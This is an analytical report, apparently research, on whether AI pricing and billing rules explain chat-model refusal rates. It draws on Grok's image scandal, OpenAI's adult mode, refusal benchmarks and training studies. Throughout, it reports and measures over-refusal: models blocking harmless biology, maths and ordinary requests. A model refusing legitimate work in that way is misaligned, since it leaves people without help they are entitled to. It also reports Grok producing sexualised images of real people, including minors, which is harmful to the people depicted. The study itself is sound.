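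However, saving money doesn't explain all of Anthropic's model switches. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, flagged biology questions are switched from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, which costs 25% more at API prices. Anthropic says it matches safeguards to each model's capabilities, and this reason fits both cases. Opus 5.5 has stricter biology classifiers than Opus 5 because it is more capable in biology.

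Anthropic also says it is working to block fewer legitimate requests, partly by using signals of how trustworthy an account is. Security professionals and life science organisations can apply for verified access with fewer restrictions. These customers have the most reason to leave if refusals interrupt their work, so the programmes may help Anthropic keep them. But requests from verified customers are also less likely to be harmful, which would justify fewer refusals under any billing rule. Anthropic's help pages don't mention cancellations.

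OpenAI's subscribers have objected to such switches. When GPT-4o and GPT-5 were among ChatGPT's main models, OpenAI began sending emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more conservative model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes many paying users as furious that they could not stay with the model they had chosen. Their anger is evidence that safety measures can reduce customers' goodwill, but it doesn't show how many people cancelled.

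Under its newer checks on biology and cybersecurity requests, OpenAI may offer the user an optional retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that these checks won't switch models silently. At the credit rates for its office tools, a 2,000-token question with an 800-token answer costs about one eighteenth as much on Luna as on GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI could probably save a good deal by making the switch automatic.

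### Grok's image tool in January 2026

The clearest case of a company tying a restriction to payment involves Grok's image tool. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and many used it to remove the subjects' clothes. Grok posted the results publicly on X.

*Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, of 24 hours of images from Grok's account on X. Oh counted roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, 85% of everything Grok generated there. The five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. Some of the images showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a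 campaign group, that put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

On 9 January, people who asked Grok for a picture on X began to get a reply that the feature was for paying subscribers. X had previously offered it free with daily limits. But people could still make pictures without paying in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

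One argument for the paywall was that subscribers have card details on file, so the authorities could in theory trace them if they misused the tool. Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. He also objected that tracing offenders helps only after they have made the image, and that the paywall put no meaningful limits on the model.

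Other critics accused xAI of selling the capability instead of removing it. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Elon Musk, called it "a money grab". Users had made explicit images from photos on her profile, including some that she said showed her as a minor. She said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, so a paywall would not have stopped them.

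The paywall fits both financial incentives of a subscription. It reduced the computing xAI used on images for people who paid no fee, and it avoided the risk that some subscribers would cancel if they lost the tool. But it was also a quick way to reduce the number of images while governments were threatening action. Britain's prime minister was open to banning X, the European Commission had ordered X to preserve documents about Grok, and three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores.

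Subscription fees weren't needed to make Grok permissive, since Oh recorded the flood of images while the tool was still free on X. xAI may have hoped that a permissive free tool would attract future subscribers or bring more people to X, but neither motive would depend on a flat fee. Under pressure, xAI first restricted the people who weren't paying. To show that the flat fee caused this, a researcher would need evidence that xAI would have acted differently if it had charged for each picture.

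By July 2026, xAI's written rules no longer based what Grok permitted on whether the user paid. The company's FAQ listed sexual content involving minors and non-consensual intimate images among the things Grok never permits, whatever the user's settings or subscription. Users could still turn on a setting for other sexual content, but xAI warned that moderation would continue. It declined to publish the specific rules because it keeps changing them to prevent misuse.

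Subscribers have also complained of overblocking. In late April 2026, Grok users reported that it was blocking both explicit and harmless picture edits with a "Content Moderated" message, according to a PiunikaWeb (2026) report based on Reddit posts. Some had paid $30 for a three-month plan just to use the image tools. By 1 May, users said explicit edits were working again in the Imagine tab, although filters still blocked some edits made through chat. xAI may have been responding to its customers, but it may equally have been fixing a fault.

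Regulators continued to pursue the January case. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, published an update on its Grok investigation in October. In early December, when an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle called the European Commission's investigation a critical test of the Digital Services Act. If such cases end in large fines, the expected loss from a harmful picture (L in the refusal threshold) will rise for every image service, regardless of how it charges users.

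### Adult content in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a version of ChatGPT that would "treat adult users like adults". The planned feature, which became known as adult mode, would have relaxed ChatGPT's refusals for adults. In early March 2026, OpenAI delayed it to work first on areas such as intelligence and personalisation, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). At that point, OpenAI still intended to release it.

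Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisers. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), advisers had warned about unhealthy emotional attachment, and failures in age checks could have exposed millions of minors to explicit material. OpenAI itself said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, as reported in Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

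ChatGPT's adult-content option still had no release date in September, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

If OpenAI cared most about keeping subscribers, it would have had a strong reason to go ahead with the feature. Investors were among those who objected, even though they would share in any extra subscription revenue. They may have expected the damage to OpenAI's reputation to cost more than the feature would earn. A flat fee also gives OpenAI a reason to avoid long companionship chats, because they use computing power without adding revenue. But its stated reasons concern its priorities and the effects on users, and would apply equally if it charged by the token.

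### What advertising could change

Advertising would earn a chat service some revenue from extra use, even by people who pay little or nothing. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, OpenAI announced plans to test ads in the free tier and Go, and to keep Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise ad-free. The announcement is about access and affordability, so any effect on refusals has to be inferred.

Suppose a service shows an ad beside one answer in ten and none beside refusals. If an answer costs 0.9 cents more to compute than a refusal, each ad must bring in more than nine cents for the service to earn more by answering than by refusing, as a seller of tokens does. If ads bring in less, refusing still saves money, but less than it would without ads.

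Advertisers might also object to some of the answers, as they do to some posts on social media. Even in a private chat, a brand could suffer if its ad appeared beside advice on self-harm and the user shared a screenshot. The service could leave ads out of sensitive conversations instead of refusing to answer. It would then earn no ad revenue from those conversations, so a refusal would again save the full 0.9 cents.

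## Do measured refusal rates follow pricing?

Developers pay for nearly all the leading AI models by the token, yet in tests from 2026 those models refused anywhere from almost none to more than 90% of the same prompts. The form of pricing therefore can't explain the differences. Finer billing rules, such as whether a company charges for refused requests, might still explain a small part of them, but finding out would take a different kind of test.

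### Biology prompts under one form of pricing

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein research. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and each set describes one task for three proteins. In one set, the model has to plan the design of a molecule that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the harmless version and a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version. In the dual-use version, which could serve medicine or cause harm, it is a bacterial toxin on the US list of dangerous agents. Each model received every prompt five times, and a panel of AI judges decided whether it had refused. The table shows the refusal rates of nine models.

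| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

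The tests date from May 2026, and several of these companies have since released newer models, but the gaps between models from the same company are still strong evidence against pricing as the main cause. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts and GPT-5.4 Mini only 4.3%, although OpenAI sells both by the token. GPT-5.5 presumably costs more per token, so under the worked model OpenAI would have more reason to let it answer. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless prompts and Opus 4.7 more than three quarters, although Weidener and colleagues tested both in the same month, under the same billing rule. Opus 4.7 caught no more dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.6 had already refused them all.

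Weidener and colleagues then used 18 of the models to estimate how refusals differed by provider, after adjusting for task and risk level. The odds of a refusal were 21.03 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Odds are refusals divided by non-refusals, so this doesn't mean that Claude refused 21 times as often. On the harmless prompts, the Claude models refused 43.8% and the other models 12.9%.

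Anthropic's models clearly refused more, but the size of the difference is uncertain, even with thousands of responses. Counting only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate runs from 14.58 to 30.34. But the comparison is between four Anthropic models and 14 others, and responses from the same model tend to be similar. Accounting for that widens the interval to between 5.70 and 77.55.

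The figure also reflects any filter that Anthropic runs alongside the model, because it measures what a customer receives. Of the 2,223 Claude refusals in the main test, 99.8% had the same reason, a safety policy, which suggests a standard block more than case-by-case judgement. Weidener and colleagues call this an effect of the "access path" and not necessarily of the model.

Anthropic apparently still charged for pre-output refusals in May 2026, but that charge is unlikely to explain any of the gap. In the worked model, charging for refusals by the token lowered the refusal threshold only from 0.71% to 0.68%. The charge depends on prompt length, and the harmless, borderline and dual-use prompts were similar in length, so Anthropic would have earned about the same from refusing any of them. When the target was a harmless human protein, the Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict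 its structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme, although no published billing rule treats those tasks differently.

The models also differ in how well they distinguish harmless prompts from risky ones. Sonnet 4.6 refused fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.5 but more dual-use ones. Not every refusal of a dual-use prompt is correct, since a scientist might want a molecule that neutralises a toxin. On a separate set of 15 prompts for plainly harmful work, the Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 refused every time, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused one attempt in 75.

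### Blocks and written refusals

A single refusal rate usually combines blocks by a filter with refusals that the model writes, and companies may bill the two differently. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports them separately for Claude Opus 5. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%, so the filter accounted for nearly three quarters of the refusals. Because customers pay for all the written refusals but only some of the filter's blocks, the combined rate of 23.6% doesn't show how many refusals earned Anthropic money.

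Refusal rates also depend on the prompts used. The models in that study refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older collection of harmless questions, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject. A researcher who compared one company's XSTest rate with another's FalseReject rate could easily mistake a difference between test sets for an effect of billing.

Filters can also differ greatly between one company's models. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tests models on problems hidden in stories. Anthropic's filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, Fable 5 on 206, Opus 5 on 176 and Sonnet 5 on 155, but didn't hinder the smaller Haiku 4.5. On the few problems that got through, Fable 5.1 scored at least 0.91 out of 1, so the blocks had little to do with its ability. Anthropic has the same rule on charging for blocks for all these models. It earned nothing from the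 blocks if they came before any output and before 24 September, when it ended its waiver.

### Models without a bill

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* covers 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers ran them directly instead of buying answers from a provider, so no provider's filters or billing affected the results. They collected more than 7.1 million responses to four sets of prompts, and AI judges classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table gives results for five models on OR-Bench, which contains both harmless and harmful prompts.

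| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Overblocking therefore ranged from almost none to two in five prompts, even though there was no charge for answers or refusals. Single words caused some mistakes. For example, when asked how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), Llama 2 declined to give instructions for harming a living being.

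Two judges from different model families agreed almost perfectly about which models refused harmless prompts most often (correlation 0.990). They agreed much less about unsafe answers (0.356), so the second column of the table is less reliable than the first.

Models from the same family tended to behave alike. Successive Llama models refused many harmless prompts and gave few unsafe answers, while the Qwen models refused few harmless prompts. The audit attributes this to post-training, when a developer teaches a finished language model how to respond to users. That explanation is plausible, but each family had only a few generations, and the differences between families in refusing harmless prompts fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

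The audit does not rule out commercial influence at an earlier stage, because some of these developers also sell access to their models and may have considered paying customers when they chose the training data. Most of the models are also small and old by late-2026 standards.

### Declining for lack of knowledge

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is based only on the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports a lowest rate of 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In a November 2026 article on OpenAI's newest models, the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

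These are different from safety refusals. Declining to give the date of a minor treaty for lack of information doesn't prevent harm, and a model with a low hallucination rate might still answer questions about weapons.

The form of pricing doesn't explain this range either, since Google and OpenAI both sell these models by the token. A seller has little financial reason to prefer guessing or abstaining, because a wrong date and "I don't know" take about the same number of tokens. The amount of reasoning may matter more, but the customer pays the same for extra reasoning tokens whether the model then guesses or abstains.

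A model can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score, 67, which is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate was roughly 57% because that rate covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis ran it with Anthropic's default fallback switched on, so the score may hide some safety refusals.

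### How training causes overblocking

Training experiments provide stronger evidence about causes than comparisons between companies, because researchers can change the training data and keep everything else the same. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary questions and answers plus 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest resisted 75%. But the models also began refusing more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

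Lu and colleagues explain this by the way learning spreads from one prompt to another. If a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt x, the change in its probability of refusing another prompt x′ is roughly proportional to how similar it finds the two:

change in P(refuse x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures whether an adjustment that changes the model's response to x also changes its response to x′. Two examples are "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" and "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" The second is an ordinary management question, but the model processes the two in similar ways. Their similarity stayed high throughout training, so training the model to refuse threats also made it more likely to refuse ordinary management questions.

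*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces overblocking to harmless phrases in the training data. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". A model trained to refuse the whole request can learn to associate those phrases with refusing.

Researchers removed the harmful part of each training prompt and gave the harmless remainder to a Llama 3 model with its safety restrictions already removed. The model refused 3.63% of these remainders before safety training and 71.37% after training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers. The rate fell to 45.38% when the remainders were reworded to resemble the originals less.

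Refusal training can also make a model refuse questions unrelated to safety. In another test, Xue and colleagues combined refusal training with about 22,000 ordinary examples, and the model's refusal rate on school maths problems rose from zero to 95.75%. When they replaced the ordinary examples with 248 harmless ones modelled on the harmful prompts, it refused only 0.99% of the maths problems. But one set of harmful prompts then succeeded 7.95% of the time instead of 1.36%. The rates are approximate because they detected refusals by looking for typical phrases.

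Labelling harmless prompts correctly during training doesn't fully prevent over-refusal. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that harmful and merely suspicious prompts looked different in the middle layers of a Llama 2 model but increasingly overlapped in later ones. The training adjustments from harmful prompts were also very similar to one another, so they added up to a strong push towards refusing that could outweigh the weaker, more varied adjustments from harmless prompts.

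The wording of training refusals also affects overblocking. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training responses that state a refusal with responses that give only the reasons against helping. Training on explicit refusals made mistaken refusals more common. Training on reasons alone led to the fewest mistaken refusals, with comparable safety, in models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. A developer could therefore reduce overblocking by rewriting its training examples, without changing the price or the rules on what to refuse.

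None of these experiments involves billing, and most use models far smaller than the ones companies sell. They show that ordinary safety training can cause more overblocking than the typical billing rules do in the worked model. Pricing could still influence refusals, because a company's billing rule can affect how much it spends on fixing the training.

### Legal and reputational risk

A company's refusal rate could also reflect its fear of a lawsuit or scandal rather than its pricing. On social media, the threat of liability has led hosts to remove lawful posts. In the worked model, this risk affects refusals far more than a per-token charge does. Raising the loss from a harmful answer from $10 to $1,000 lowers the refusal threshold a hundredfold, while making refusals free raises it by about 4%. If two companies differ even slightly in their estimates of what a biological attack traced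 to their model would cost them, that difference could easily affect their refusal rates more than their billing rules do.

Anthropic said it made the filters on Fable 5 strict because of the risk of misuse. Bricken and colleagues also said that handing every biology and cybersecurity topic to Opus 4.8 let Anthropic offer Fable's abilities sooner in other areas. An earlier launch is a commercial motive for overblocking, but it is separate from earning money on refusals, since Anthropic had just stopped charging for most of the blocks.

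National law is a poor predictor of refusals in the biology test. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 both come from Chinese companies, yet one refused 91.5% of the harmless prompts and the other refused none. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian models, but their test was too small to rule one out and included only one European model. Companies in the same country can also differ in their customers, their wealth and how much a scandal would hurt them.

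### Using Anthropic's billing change

Anthropic resumed charging for some categories of refusal on 24 September 2026. A researcher could hold many of these influences constant by sending the same harmless prompts to the same model before and after that date, then comparing refusal rates in biology, where charges resumed, with those in cybersecurity, where blocks before any output stayed free. The numbers in the table are invented.

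| Category | Mistaken refusals while free | Mistaken refusals after 24 September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, billed again | 2.0% | 3.0% | +1.0 points |
| Cybersecurity, still free | 6.0% | 6.4% | +0.4 points |

If Anthropic had become stricter overall, refusals would have risen in both categories. Subtracting the change in cybersecurity from the change in biology, a method economists call difference-in-differences, leaves 0.6 percentage points that might be due to billing.

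The method works only if the two categories would have changed by the same amount without the new charges, and here they probably wouldn't have. Anthropic resumed billing in the categories where it had already measured few false positives. Cybersecurity had more mistakes left to fix, and Anthropic had promised to keep reducing them. If better engineering cut mistaken refusals in cybersecurity from 6% to 4% while those in biology stayed at 0.1%, the calculation would wrongly show that billing had increased mistaken refusals by two percentage points.

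Chance could mislead the researcher in the same direction. Suppose a classifier really refuses 0.10% of harmless biology requests, but Anthropic's sample happens to show 0.07%, and the company adds the category to its billed list because of that figure. The next sample will probably be closer to 0.10%. Overblocking would then seem to rise after billing began, although the classifier's true refusal rate had not changed.

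Anthropic may also change its list of billed categories, which could unintentionally hide an effect. If charging for a category led to more mistakes and Anthropic then dropped it from the list, a researcher looking only at the remaining categories would miss the effect.

The test needs many prompts but isn't expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mistaken refusals from 0.1% to 0.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 23,500 different harmless prompts in each period. A 2,000-token question and an 800-token answer from Fable 5.2 cost 4.8 cents, so each period would cost about $1,100. The comparison with cybersecurity would add to that cost. More prompts can't make up for having only five named categories, any of which could change for reasons specific to it.

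Researchers also need measurements from before the change. The *RefusalBench* prompts are public and fixed, and Weidener and colleagues ran them in May, when Anthropic apparently charged for early blocks. Running the same prompts on Opus 4.7 during the free period, from 2 June to 24 September, would show whether refusals fell when the charge ended. The June waiver covered all of Anthropic's production models and categories, so the comparison group would have to be another company's models. Researchers could also start monthly runs now to have a baseline in case the list changes again.

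In *Issue*, the customer's complaint about Gemini 3.1 Pro, the alleged move from free blocks to billed refusals came with a new model, so even reliable refusal rates from before and after couldn't separate the effect of the charge from that of the model.

### Assigning billing rules at random

An experiment could avoid the selection problem by assigning the fee at random. Suppose xAI waived its five-cent fee for a random half of the developers who use Grok, and researchers then sent the same harmless prompts to both groups' apps. The two groups would start out alike on average, so if the apps still subject to the fee refused more of the prompts, the fee would probably have caused their developers to overblock.

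This would test the developers' filters but not xAI's. If xAI ran a single filter for all its customers, it would wrongly block both groups equally often, no matter how much the fee had influenced its settings. To measure the fee's effect on the provider, a company would have to let separate teams adjust the filters for the two groups, with each team responsible for the income from its own customers. A company might reasonably refuse to do this for questions about weapons, but it could limit the experiment to milder subjects, such as insults or song lyrics, and keep the same strict filter for dangerous requests.

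Random assignment could also show whether charging for mistaken refusals drives customers away. Suppose that 2% of customers cancel after paying for a mistaken refusal and 1.5% cancel after a free one, and that each customer is worth $100 in future profit. Charging would then cost the company an average of 50 cents in future profit per mistake, far more than the 1.6 cents Anthropic collects for refusing a 2,000-token prompt. If the cancellation rates were the same, nearly all of the charge would be added profit.

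### One model from two sellers

Researchers without a company's cooperation could compare two sellers of the same model, one that charges for blocked prompts and one that doesn't. Claude is unsuitable because Anthropic applies the same billing rules for refusals on every platform. OpenAI's models look more promising, since Microsoft also sells them through Azure. But according to *Silent Updates* (2026), Azure has a content filter on by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Extra refusals on Azure might therefore come from Microsoft's caution towards its business customers rather than its pricing.

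In *API Issue*, an August 2026 forum thread, developers complain that OpenAI's API refuses harmless picture requests that ChatGPT accepts, such as a television aerobics class in gothic costume. Another developer, who uses only the API, hasn't had the problem. If saving on computing drove refusals, ChatGPT's flat-rate subscribers should get more of them than API users, but the complaints describe the opposite. The posts don't show how often either service refuses, though, and ChatGPT may rewrite a request before drawing the picture.

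Open-weight models allow a cleaner test because many companies host the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes hosts that sell models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi at different prices and with different safety filters. Some hosts also compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which might change how it responds. *Silent Updates* found that only one of seven hosts publishes the compression settings for each model.

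A researcher could partly address this by running an uncompressed copy of the model as a baseline. If the copy refused 3% of a set of harmless prompts, one host 5% and another 3.5%, the hosts' own filters or changes to the model would account for roughly two percentage points at the first host and half a point at the second. Repeating this for many hosts would show whether those that charge for blocks add more refusals. But hosts choose their own billing rules, and a cautious company might prefer both strict filters and a charge, so a correlation wouldn't show that charging causes refusals. The most useful case would be a host that starts or stops charging for blocks while its competitors keep their rules and the baseline copy stays the same.
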